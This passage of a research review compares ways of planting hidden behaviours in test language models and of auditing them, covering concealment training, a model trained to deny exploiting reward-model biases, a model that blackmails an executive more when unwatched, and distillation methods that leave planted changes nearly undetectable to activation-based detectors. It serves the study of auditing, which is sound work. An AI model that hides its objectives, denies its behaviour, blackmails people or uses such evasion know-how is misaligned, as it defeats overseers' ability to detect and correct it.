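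Before the training in concealment, all the document-trained models often admitted to their behaviour, while most of the transcript-trained ones did not do so reliably. The document-trained models still confessed more afterwards. This makes sense, since the documents describe the behaviour and the model can repeat that description. The instructions for writing the documents also specified that PRISM-4 denies having the behaviour, but reading about this denial evidently did little to make the model deny it. The teacher that wrote the transcripts had itself been told to deny everything, and its answers may have passed on some of that reticence. A fair comparison of the two methods would have to control what the models learn about self-disclosure from each dataset.

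The auditor in this benchmark was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and after 25,000 tokens of its own text it made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess captured the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. (The researchers had found an error in the KTO data and retrained those models, and these figures come from the corrected versions.)

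The gap in audit success between document-trained and transcript-trained models depended on the auditor's tools. Among models with the weaker concealment training, an auditor that could only chat succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and about 34% on transcript-trained ones. Tools that read or edit activations raised success on document-trained models to 46.9% but did not change it on transcript-trained ones. The most effective tool, which wrote many openings of raw text and had the model continue them without chat formatting, raised success on document-trained models to 86.6%.

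That last result mostly reflects the training format. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will write more of them when given the first line. An assistant whose values had shifted during preference training would have no such documents to continue, so a high score on document-trained copies is little evidence that the tool would work on it. Training on transcripts can leave a similar trace. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When an auditor had it generate the *user's* messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked there, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on the transcript-trained version.

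The planting method may hardly affect how easily an overt behaviour is found. An auditor with no extra tools found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs across the four models that had it, presumably because a model that withholds information from its users can be caught doing so in conversation. The same auditor found a document-trained model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, but in 14 of 16 when it had a tool that translates activations into sentences. The animal-welfare copy in this report's example should be harder to catch than AuditBench's version, because it states the price honestly and orders the cheap eggs if the client insists.

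### Seven training methods at matched strength

Szablewski and colleagues dealt with unequal strength by tuning. The October 2026 version of their study covers 61 trained 1-billion-parameter models built on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They planted the false cake facts, the preference for Italian food or the habit of mentioning submarines, and held nearly all the copies within about six points of a reference copy for each behaviour. A few cake copies trained on documents fell slightly further below the reference.

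Six of the seven methods start from a finished assistant and train it on documents, demonstrations or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, *integrated DPO*, produces the reference copy by starting from the checkpoint before OLMo's preference training and repeating that whole stage with a small part of the data altered. For Italian food, a language model rewrote the preferred answer in about 1.2% of the 378,301 pairs to favour an Italian dish and left the rejected answer unchanged. For submarines, the researchers took pairs on military topics from another dataset, rewrote the preferred answer to mention submarines, and used its original wording as the rejected answer. For the cakes, they generated new pairs that differed in a single fact.

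The model therefore picks up the behaviour along with everything else that preference training teaches, much as it might if the original data had contained an unnoticed slant. The researchers first tried a simpler method, swapping the labels on pairs where the rejected answer already showed the behaviour. They gave this up because suitable pairs were scarce and because reversing a label assigned for safety or helpfulness would also reverse that lesson. Integrated DPO also needs more compute, with a run taking about four hours on four H100 processors, compared with half an hour on one A100 for the other methods. It also requires a model whose training data is public. Gemma's isn't, so for Gemma they ran OLMo's preference stage on top of the finished model.

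The main detector in the study was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues ran each copy and its ancestor on 20 prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour, subtracted the activations, and fed the differences to the oracle with general requests to describe them. A second language model, which was not told about the behaviour, read 250 of these descriptions at a time and guessed what training had introduced. Judges who had been given the answer marked the guesses. The score is how often they marked a guess correct, at the better of two layers.

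The trained copies averaged 41.1% and the integrated copies 10.8%. Integrated DPO was lowest or nearly lowest for every behaviour and both base models, and the same was true when the researchers tried to find the behaviour by steering with the activation differences. An auditor who read only the models' ordinary answers found almost nothing in most of the copies, with the excluded OLMo submarine copies the main exception.

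The integrated copies showed their behaviour about as often as the others, but the oracle identified it about a quarter as often. This is the best evidence so far that separate, narrow training makes a change easier to find. The integrated copies still aren't equivalent to a natural shift, because the researchers deliberately altered only one stage of training. They expect a behaviour introduced earlier, for example in pretraining, to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

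### Students of trained and prompted teachers

Szablewski and colleagues also used their altered models as teachers. Each teacher answered the prompts from its own training set, and a clean student model from the other family trained on those answers until it matched the teacher's expression rate. Teacher and student had different base models to rule out the hidden transfer that Cloud and colleagues found. This produced 96 students, and the analysis includes 87 of them.

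The oracle identified the behaviour in 16.3% of verdicts for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for directly trained copies of the same base models. The result depended heavily on how the teacher had learned the behaviour:

| How the teacher was trained | Oracle's accuracy on the students |
|---|---|
| DPO, including integrated DPO | 5.6% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |

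The change was nearly undetectable in the students of DPO teachers. Students of ordinary DPO teachers, at 6.0%, were even harder to detect than the integrated copies, and making them did not require repeating the original preference stage. When the researchers checked for false positives by having the judge for one behaviour mark guesses about copies with another, the upper bounds reached 6.4% at one layer and were zero at the other.

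Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained copies are easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student trains only on its teacher's answers, in which the planted behaviour appears among the teacher's normal ways of writing. This explanation would also fit the low figure for DPO teachers. The two answers in a DPO pair share most of their style, so the contrast between them teaches less of it. A teacher trained on demonstrations learns to copy the whole answer and may pass some of its style on to the student, though nobody has tested this last step.

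Szablewski and colleagues also tested distillation from prompted teachers. They gave unaltered models a system prompt that asked for each behaviour, and the oracle read the difference between activations with and without that prompt. These prompted models were among the easiest to read, and their 12 students were much easier to read than the students of trained teachers. The 16.3% figure therefore applies to distillation from teachers that had learned the behaviour through training, not to distillation in general.

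Even so, the comparison doesn't show that prompting is the cause. The prompted teachers' habits leaked into unrelated answers far more often than the trained teachers' did, and some of their students inherited this. Submarines appeared in 3.2% of unrelated answers from one student of a prompted teacher, compared with at most 0.2% for students of teachers trained with DPO or demonstrations. Some prompted teachers' students could also be identified just by reading their ordinary answers. The oracle works from unrelated prompts, where a leaking habit would show. A fair test would first reduce the leakage and then compare the students again.

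For the animal-welfare copy, these results suggest adding a step. The researcher would plant the value in one model with DPO, have that model answer a wide range of questions, and train a clean model from another family on the answers. It is unknown whether this works when the teacher and student share a base model. The student might then pick up the teacher's internal marks along with the value, just as students of cat-loving teachers picked up a direction for cats.

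### Why the ranking keeps changing

Szablewski and colleagues found no fixed order of methods from most to least detectable. The table gives *logit lens* results for their OLMo copies. The logit lens decodes an activation vector into words as if it came from the model's final layer. The researchers used it to decode the average activation differences on chat data, then added up the probability on words related to the planted behaviour. Each entry is the higher of the results for the last two layers, and many of the smallest values are probably noise.

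| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| DPO | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.8% |
| DPO, mixed data | under 0.1% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Demonstrations | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Documents | 2.4% | under 0.1% | excluded |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | under 0.1% | excluded |

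Changes planted with documents were easy to find for the cake facts but left almost no signal for Italian food. Changes planted with demonstrations produced almost no signal for either of those, but the strongest signal of all for submarines.

Part of the explanation is that the training data used for a method, such as DPO or demonstrations, differed between behaviours. The cake data was synthetic, while much of the submarine data came from existing datasets. When the researchers trained new submarine copies on synthetic data, at a similar strength, the habit was generally harder to find with the logit lens and steering, and the order of the methods changed. They haven't worked out which features of the data are responsible.

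Matching the methods' strength also means varying the amount of training. With unmixed DPO, OLMo needed 368 examples to reach the required rate for submarines and 2,688 for the cake facts, while Gemma needed only 384 for the cake facts. A method may therefore leave stronger traces in one model than in another because that model needed more training. The oracle's ranking was similar on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but differed considerably for the cake facts.

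The choice of layer can also reverse which method appears to hide a change better, so a tester who looks at only one layer may draw the wrong conclusion. In the second-to-last layer, submarine-related words got 10.1% of the probability for the DPO copy and 0.3% for the demonstration copy. In the last layer, the figures were 20.8% and 68.7%.

Access to an earlier model matters even more. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the demonstration copy's activations without subtracting the earlier model's, the 68.7% fell to about 0.001%. For Italian food, the oracle's accuracy varied widely between methods when it was given the difference in activations, but hardly varied otherwise. A company that checks a new assistant against the previous one has this advantage, though the two will also differ in many unrelated ways.

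Damage from training can also make a copy harder to read. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the three requirements for a valid test model, re-audited 19 of these copies. The logit lens found the planted behaviour more easily in copies that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their ability to chat (0.61). A copy that is hard to read because training damaged it is not a realistic hard case. The audit also confirmed that documents had left traces in the cake copies' activations, which scored 75% to 78% on a scale where 100% means no more trace of the topic than in the parent.

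Chance in the training run is a less likely explanation. Copies of the model trained on the same cake data in three different orders mostly got similar detection scores. But almost every method's change was hard to detect on the cake facts, so the scores had little room to vary.

### Does mixing in other data help?

Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted change. At matched strength, mixing did not reliably make the change harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues mixed planted and unrelated data in equal amounts and used the activation oracle to compare eight pairs of OLMo copies. Mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two pairs, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

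Results for the students were just as inconsistent. Mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy by an average of 17.4 points for students of demonstration-trained teachers, raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers, and barely changed it for students of DPO teachers, perhaps because there was little left to hide.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. Minder and colleagues held the number of documents fixed, so the added web text diluted the planted facts as well as the marks. Szablewski and colleagues retuned each mixed copy until it showed the behaviour as often as the unmixed one, which sometimes meant training harder. The mixed DPO copy with the cake facts was trained on about 6,750 planted pairs, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed copy. For Italian food, the mixed DPO copy was trained at ten times the learning rate, and it is the copy in the table above in which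 mixing made the behaviour more legible. Harder training can't be the whole explanation, because in other cases the mixed and unmixed copies had similar training.

The starting points also differed. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents on a single subject, while none of the OLMo or Gemma copies in the other study saw more than 960 planted documents. Adding varied data helps a badly overfitted model more. After the experiments, Szablewski and colleagues discovered that about 36% of the general conversations in the dataset they had mixed into the DPO and demonstration training were duplicates.

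Mixing may still help keep the planted subject out of unrelated answers, as it did with synthetic documents, but a researcher can't assume that the mixed copy is the harder test for a detector.

### What nobody has compared yet

The matched comparison used models with 1 billion parameters, which are probably too small for the more sophisticated behaviours that auditors worry about. Training also updated all the weights, whereas most test models use LoRA adapters. The planted changes were a set of facts, a habit and a taste in food, none of which required the model to give up one thing it valued for another. The preference for Italian food comes closest to a value, but training made the model express it only slightly more often, so the differences between methods are based on a small effect.

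AuditBench uses models 70 times larger, and several of their behaviours, such as concern for animals, look much more like values. But it doesn't match the strength of the behaviour across training methods, and it includes no models trained with DPO to show the behaviour initially. Extending the matched comparison to values would require tuning several copies of a larger model to the same score on a set of value conflicts, then checking that they also respond similarly when the price of the welfare option rises.

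Neither study includes steered test models; both use steering only to find a change that training had planted. Model diffing at the steered layer should find the added vector immediately. Detection would be harder from a later layer or from the model's answers alone, and nobody has compared such a detector's scores on steered and trained copies of equal strength. The prompted models weakly suggest that steered models would be easy to read, since a prompt can act much like an added vector and the prompted models were among the easiest to read, but their leakage makes even that uncertain.

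## Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a value can damage unrelated abilities. If the animal-welfare copy also rambles or contradicts itself, an auditor may notice that something is wrong without finding the value, or may miss the value because the copy can't give a sensible answer. Wang and colleagues reviewed the measurements from eleven earlier projects. All reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported how well the model could still chat.

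### The Arcadia note and the replies to it

In June 2026, a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment published *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note on its first two to three weeks of exploratory work. The team tested the AuditBench models, the personas from Open Character Training, and several models with emergent misalignment. It compared them with their parent models on general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark), following precise instructions such as length limits (IFEval), needless refusals, prediction of ordinary web text, and coherence of preferences.

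To measure coherence, a tester has the model choose between many pairs of items and fits a utility to each item. In the fitted model, an item's utility varies around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Decisiveness* is the average of $|2P(x \succ y) - 1|$ over all pairs. It is 0 for a model that might as well toss a coin and 1 for a model that always chooses the same way. A planted value can change which items win without lowering this score.

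Almost every test model was much less decisive than its parent. Most kept their general knowledge but followed instructions less reliably and predicted web text less well, and none came close to its parent on the whole set of tests. One AuditBench model, a copy of Qwen3-14B that defers to its users, used its reasoning block correctly in 56% of answers, compared with 100% for the parent. It sometimes left the block out or filled it with stray tokens. When the team forced it to open the block, it still seemed able to reason there.

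An AuditBench author replied that the team had trained its models without reasoning because it is harder to train a model to keep a secret when it reasons aloud. For Qwen, the team wrote a new chat template with no reasoning tags, so the 56% probably results from this format. The team hardly used the Qwen models afterwards, and all its core results came from Llama. Another commenter had seen similar damage after training Qwen3-32B on answers without reasoning. Updating all the weights destroyed its ability to reason, while LoRA training sometimes left it odd and sometimes completely normal.

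Another reply was that decisiveness might measure something real, but the rest of the evidence was weak because an assistant doesn't need to predict web text, the losses on MMLU were small, and a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to miss some precise instructions. On this view, the planted traits are simply too prominent, which is a problem for testing auditors but not for studying extreme characters or emergent misalignment.

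*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) replicated the loss of decisiveness and also found it on Llama. The study planted four of the AuditBench behaviours again, including the concern for animals, and tested the copies after the document stage. Average decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4 (out of 100) on Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 on Llama 3.3 70B. In the fitted model, the Llama parent picks its favoured item about 92% of the time and the copies about 71%. The documents used no chat template, so the template can't explain the drop.

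A loss like that can be mistaken for a planted value. Suppose the parent picks free-range eggs in 30 of 100 conflicts. If training only makes the copy's choices more random, that figure might drift to 50. The normalised shift score would then be 0.29, which is within the range of average shifts that Liu and colleagues got from single-value training. A tester can distinguish randomness from a planted value by including conflicts in which the parent usually sides with the animals. More random choices would lower the copy's scores on these conflicts, but a real increase in concern for animals should not.

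### Answers that contradict each other

An undamaged model can also show low decisiveness, because it has to name one of two items even when it has no preference between them. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that made models choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

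To rule out indifference as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that either had high stakes or had clearly desirable answers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and a judge sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. With $p_k$ as the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

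and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. A model that consistently declines to answer counts as holding one position.

The unmodified models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged $H = 0.06$, or about 1.06 positions per question. The narrowly trained copies of GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 to 0.85 higher, or 1.1 to 2.3 times as many positions. When asked 20 times who it was, the copy trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Earlier work described another copy, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, as adopting a Hitler persona. That copy was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was.

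The copies trained on politically slanted economics answers were the closest match to a planted value. Mixing in harmless data restored their coherence to the parent model's level, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials. Rewriting the answers in a more conversational tone made no difference. For the misaligned copies, adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered the spread by 0.16 to 0.33, but it was still far from the unmodified models' level.

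### Training text that leaks out

In the AuditBench documents, a fictional laboratory called Nexus built the assistant PRISM-4. The Arcadia team sampled 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models, without the system prompt that names PRISM-4, and found "Nexus" or "PRISM-4" in 15.2% of them. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the model's hidden behaviour as if it were documented fact. These figures suggest that about three in every 100 completions revealed the behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

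The leaks also make an effective detector possible. In a reply to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a small team of independent researchers described a method it had published in May 2026. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

The auditor has the test model complete many short openings, then ranks the completions by how much lower their perplexity is under the test model than under a trusted reference model. Text that is likely under the test model but unlikely under the reference ranks highest. For many published test models, including some with hidden triggers, the top 10 or 100 completions revealed the planted behaviour, occasionally in the exact words of the training data.

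In results the team had not yet published, an auditor with this tool found the hidden behaviour in 73% of AuditBench runs on average, more than with any other tool tested. On document-trained models, it found the behaviour in nearly all the runs. The researchers regard this as a fault in the test models, because a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would have no such training documents to leak.

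Some document-trained models also fail to stop generating text when an answer should end. The Apollo researchers found that gpt-oss-120b could produce gibberish in 2% to 10% of its answers after document training. These answers began normally, then trailed off into random tokens or something like a web page. Kimi K2.5 produced almost no gibberish. The researchers suspected that training on plain documents had made the model less likely to produce the token that ends an answer, but adding that token to the documents wasn't enough to fix the problem. A tester who sees gibberish may do better to change the parent model than to keep adjusting the documents.

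### Telling real things from invented ones

Synthetic documents often present invented companies and people as real. Nutter and colleagues found that models trained on them also begin to accept fictional things that the documents never mention, which they call *reality drift*. They gave each model a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Tyrell Corporation real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of the two endings:

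$$b(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}.$$

They averaged this over several wordings for about 150 names, some real, some from famous fiction and some they had made up. The *separation* is the average for real things minus the average for unreal ones. A separation of 100 points is perfect, and 0 means the model doesn't distinguish real things from unreal ones.

After document training, Qwen3-14B put the chance that the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* is real at 53%, up from 3%. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%. The figures in the table are out of 100 and averaged over the four planted behaviours. The grafted copies, explained below, learned the documents in a different way.

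| Model | Planted behaviour | Separation, real from made-up | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, parent | 24.5 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, document-trained | 60.9 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 53.6 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, parent | 27.2 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, document-trained | 74.6 | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 42.5 | 66.1 | 73.3 |

A probe on the activations also showed a smaller separation between real and made-up things, but mostly because its estimate for real things fell. In Qwen, the estimate fell from 76% to 60% for real things and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up things. Training may therefore blur the distinction in both directions, even if the answers show only that the model became more credulous.

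Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar test on 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on documents about a single false fact. On a scale from 0 to 1, separation from invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620, while separation from famous fiction fell only to 0.925. Scores for general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics changed no more than would be expected from noise, so a builder who ran only those benchmarks would have missed the damage.

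Putting a tag in front of every document, as Slocum and colleagues recommend, reduces the drift. In Nutter and colleagues' Qwen copies, the tag lowered the average credit for made-up things from 59% to 28%, but it also lowered the score for the planted behaviour by about 13 points. For the animal-welfare copy, leaving invented names out of the documents might be a precaution that weakens the planted behaviour less. Slocum and colleagues found that planted facts took hold equally well without such names, though nobody has tested whether leaving them out prevents the drift.

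### Damage from the method and damage from the settings

Nutter and colleagues suspected that documents do most harm when a model has already become an assistant, because the new training interferes with what the assistant training taught. They tested this by *grafting*. They trained a LoRA adapter on the base model and then added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta_{\text{base}}.$$

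The grafted copies in the table are much less damaged, but on Llama they also show the planted behaviour far less, and a weaker change would probably do less harm.

A comparison on five false facts addresses this objection by using an earlier checkpoint from the ordinary document training of Qwen3-14B, when belief in the facts was 84%, close to the graft's 82%. Decisiveness was 33.1 for the ordinary copy and 60.1 for the graft, compared with 65.3 for the parent. The average capability score was 66.3 for the ordinary copy and 78.1 for the graft, compared with 78.9 for the parent. Finishing the ordinary training lowered decisiveness only a little further, to 30.6, so stopping at the earlier checkpoint would have avoided little of the damage.

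Results were similar on OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose intermediate checkpoints are public. The researchers trained adapters for the animal-welfare behaviour at several stages and added each to the final assistant. Adapters from any stage after assistant training had begun lowered its decisiveness by 17 to 29 points. The adapter from before that training did not lower it, but again produced a weaker planted behaviour (42 against 57). In a separate experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the documents before assistant training, as a developer might. That copy rated made-up things as real only 5 points more often than a control copy trained without the documents.

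This damage therefore seems to come from applying document training to a finished assistant, which is how most builders use the method. Careful settings reduce the damage but don't remove it. In one experiment that updated all the weights, document training cut a model's score on school mathematics from 82% to 3%, and lower learning rates reduced this loss only by weakening the planted behaviour. The loss may be smaller in the largest models. In the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decisiveness fell only from 67.7 to 56.8, although that was a single training run.

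Grafting needs a public base model, which gpt-oss doesn't have. It also works less well with demonstrations. When the researchers grafted an adapter trained on bad medical advice, the assistant showed almost no broad misalignment until they multiplied the adapter by about 2.5 to 3. At a factor of 3, 15.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 15.0% after ordinary training.

When a model is trained on demonstrations, more of the damage comes from the data and the objective. Wang and colleagues re-examined published models trained on one-word answers to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. When asked to explain a decision, these models could return nothing. Retraining on the same rules with DPO restored much of the lost knowledge, chat quality and natural reasoning. The team also planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical answers. Among copies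 that all showed the bias adequately, those trained with DPO kept more of the parent's medical accuracy than those trained on demonstrations, by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is the parent's level.

Graham and colleagues restored coherence by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, but in all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, doing so made the copy's reasoning less like the parent's. After training on one such mixture, the copy used bullet lists in 11.1% of its reasoning passages, compared with 1.5% for the parent. These results are compatible because general data can weaken the effects of narrow training while also changing the model's style. Using the parent's own answers to the extra prompts, as Sutradhar and Roger did, might restore coherence without changing the style.

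Scaling down a finished adapter is another repair that takes little compute. For a copy of the model biased by patients' age, Wang and colleagues could reduce the adapter to 0.8 of its strength without making the bias less frequent. Medical accuracy recovered as they scaled it down, but at 0.6 the bias was too rare to meet their threshold. The coefficient in activation steering gives similar control, since weaker steering harms the text less.

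Much less is known about distillation. The Open Character Training personas, which were distilled from a prompted teacher, were among the models that lost decisiveness in the Arcadia tests. But those personas were meant to change the assistant's whole manner, so they are weak evidence of what a model would lose if its teacher had only one mild extra value.

### A testbed that told its builders little

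A test model can also fail because the planted property isn't reliably there. A group of research fellows and their mentor set out to build deceptive models that behave well when they are told someone is watching and badly otherwise, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote six kinds of task, each with about 100 variations, and measured

$$P(\text{misbehaves} \mid \text{unwatched}) - P(\text{misbehaves} \mid \text{watched}).$$

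One model, given a system prompt to advance American interests, blackmailed an executive in 60% of unwatched runs and 40% of watched ones, so it was hardly hiding the behaviour. Training another model on synthetic documents about accidents with AI-controlled weapons strengthened its objections to military uses of AI. Across the collection, the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour was large on some tasks and small on others, which made the builders less confident that the models were faking good behaviour at all.

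The group tried two detectors on eight combinations of model and task. The detectors did well on some and close to chance on others. The mentor judged the results uninformative because the models were too simple for the findings to carry over even to the best current systems. With so few cases and an unsteady planted behaviour, a miss could also mean there was nothing to detect. The mentor thought the work would have gone much faster if the group had known from the start how to measure whether its models were deceptive. The mentor would now prefer hundreds of varied test models to a few carefully made ones.

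### Checks to report

Some builders already publish a broad set of checks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that deliberately underperform at finding hard software vulnerabilities, and gives their scores for instruction-following, science, mathematics, coding and decisiveness. Their general abilities stayed close to the parent's. For a planted value, a builder should run the following on the test model, its parent and a control copy trained on neutral data:

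- The expression rate and control rate, given separately for each kind of task, so that a reader can see where the planted value is missing.
- Knowledge, instruction-following, and mathematics with written working. A knowledge test alone misses too much.
- The quality of ordinary conversation, including how often answers fail to stop and, for a reasoning model, how often it uses its reasoning block properly.
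- Decisiveness, together with repeated answers to clear questions, to show whether the copy contradicts itself.
- Separation of real from invented things, especially if the training documents made up people or companies.
- A search of unrelated completions for names and phrases from the training data, followed by a ranking against the parent's perplexity.
- The parent checkpoint, chat template, data mixture and adapter strength, since each of these can cause or cure some of the damage.

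The Arcadia team and Wang et al. both warn against optimising a model to pass the checks. A builder who keeps adjusting the copy until every score looks normal should save a few tests until the end.

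## What later training does to the planted change

Builders usually measure a test model right after planting the change. But a company's next assistant might go through several more stages of training after its values start to shift, and each stage could weaken the shift, strengthen it or change its effects. Some researchers have therefore planted a change early and then kept training the model.

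### Documents first, then examples

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model in stages to secretly seek high scores from its *reward model*, which scores answers during reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring answers more likely). They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used supervised training on a prompted model's answers, followed by reinforcement learning, to teach it to exploit the biases and hide why it did so.

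Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the recipe on Llama 3.3 70B but replaced the supervised training and reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from the document-trained model, some with a system prompt telling it to maximise its score. They scored each answer by the number of biases it exploited and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They also held five biases out of the DPO data by removing any example where one of the five could have applied.

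After DPO, the model also exploited the held-out biases more often, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of habits. One internal feature is further evidence of this, because it was active both on the training documents and when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a needless decimal place or recommending a film.

But the documents had described the held-out biases too. In a harder test, the prompt included a news article that revealed a new bias. Llama exploited this bias only slightly more when the article attributed it to a reward model rather than to someone else, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, that difference grew by 11 points over training. The Llama copy's objective may therefore not extend far beyond the biases the documents described.

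Supervised training on the high-scoring answers worked less well than DPO. It increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones to below the level seen after training on the documents alone. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. Supervised training would teach the model to copy that omission. Both answers in a DPO pair would usually share the omission, so the contrast between them wouldn't teach it.

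For the animal-welfare copy, the documents could describe an assistant that considers animals when it advises on food, clothing and pest control. DPO would then cover only food, leaving the other two subjects for testing. With supervised training, a few answers that recommend glue traps without mentioning animal welfare might partly undo the documents' effect.

A final stage of DPO trained the Llama copy to deny its objective. The model then almost never confessed to an automated interrogator, but it exploited biases about as often as before, so anyone who measured the planted change by interview would have concluded that it was gone.

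The two models that had the same cheese preferences for different reasons were trained with a similar method, which Li and colleagues (2026) call *Model Spec Midtraining*. Midtraining is extra training between pretraining and the stages that produce an assistant. In this stage, one model trained on documents that explained the preferences by support for America, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. Both models then trained on the same demonstrations.

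To show that the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations, it isn't enough for the final model to hold the value. The documents could have planted it by themselves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* therefore proposes measuring the interaction

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{demonstrations}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where $T$ is the strength of the value after each combination of training. Suppose the parent chooses the hens' welfare in 30 of 100 conflicts, a copy trained on documents in 40, one trained on demonstrations in 45, and one trained on both in 70. The interaction is $70 - 45 - 40 + 30 = 15$ points.

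In an approximate reproduction on six models with two values each, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama had the largest effect when the value was support for America but none when it was affordability, and Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. Each case rests on a single training run. Documents can steer later learning, but they don't do so reliably at this scale.

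### How much survives unrelated training

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (April 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a planted value. Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to animals.

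The researchers scored the copies on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations such as spraying a cornfield or collecting an unknown deep-sea species. A judge model marks each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it suggests ways to reduce harm.

| Unrelated examples after planting | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
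| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

A lead of 36 points shrank to six and then to half a point, which was no longer statistically significant. The later training was also milder, with a quarter of the learning rate and half the adapter rank used to plant the value. A commercial assistant would train on far more than 5,000 examples.

The first row compares documents with demonstrations unfairly, because the two copies trained on very different amounts of text. The loss covered every token of the documents, but in the demonstrations it covered only the assistant's answers, which averaged 74 tokens. The copy trained on documents therefore saw 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times the 0.19 million for the copy trained on demonstrations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and present the result as a comparison of two whole training procedures.

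The scores also depend partly on how well a model answers questions. General instruction training raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. The question-and-answer copy gained ten points from the last 2,500 examples, none of which were about animals. The near-tie in the last row probably arose because the value faded in one copy while both copies got better at answering questions.

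Brazilek and Tidmarsh report in their abstract that the advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples. This fits the measurements better than the claim in their list of contributions that the increases are robust and survive conventional fine-tuning. Their conclusion that documents proved more robust than question-and-answer training is also hard to accept, because the document-trained copy lost about 25 points and the copy trained on questions and answers lost none. The document-trained copy kept a lead for a while because it had started so far ahead.

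After instruction training, copies trained on the animal documents still showed more compassion towards humans than copies trained on documents about urban density, though the test had only 15 questions. In a separate experiment, later supervised training greatly reduced compassion for animals, while later reinforcement learning towards generally helpful answers did not.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test with a larger model and much more data. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly. They then trained both copies, and a third that had seen neither set of documents, to reason on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, without any safety training.

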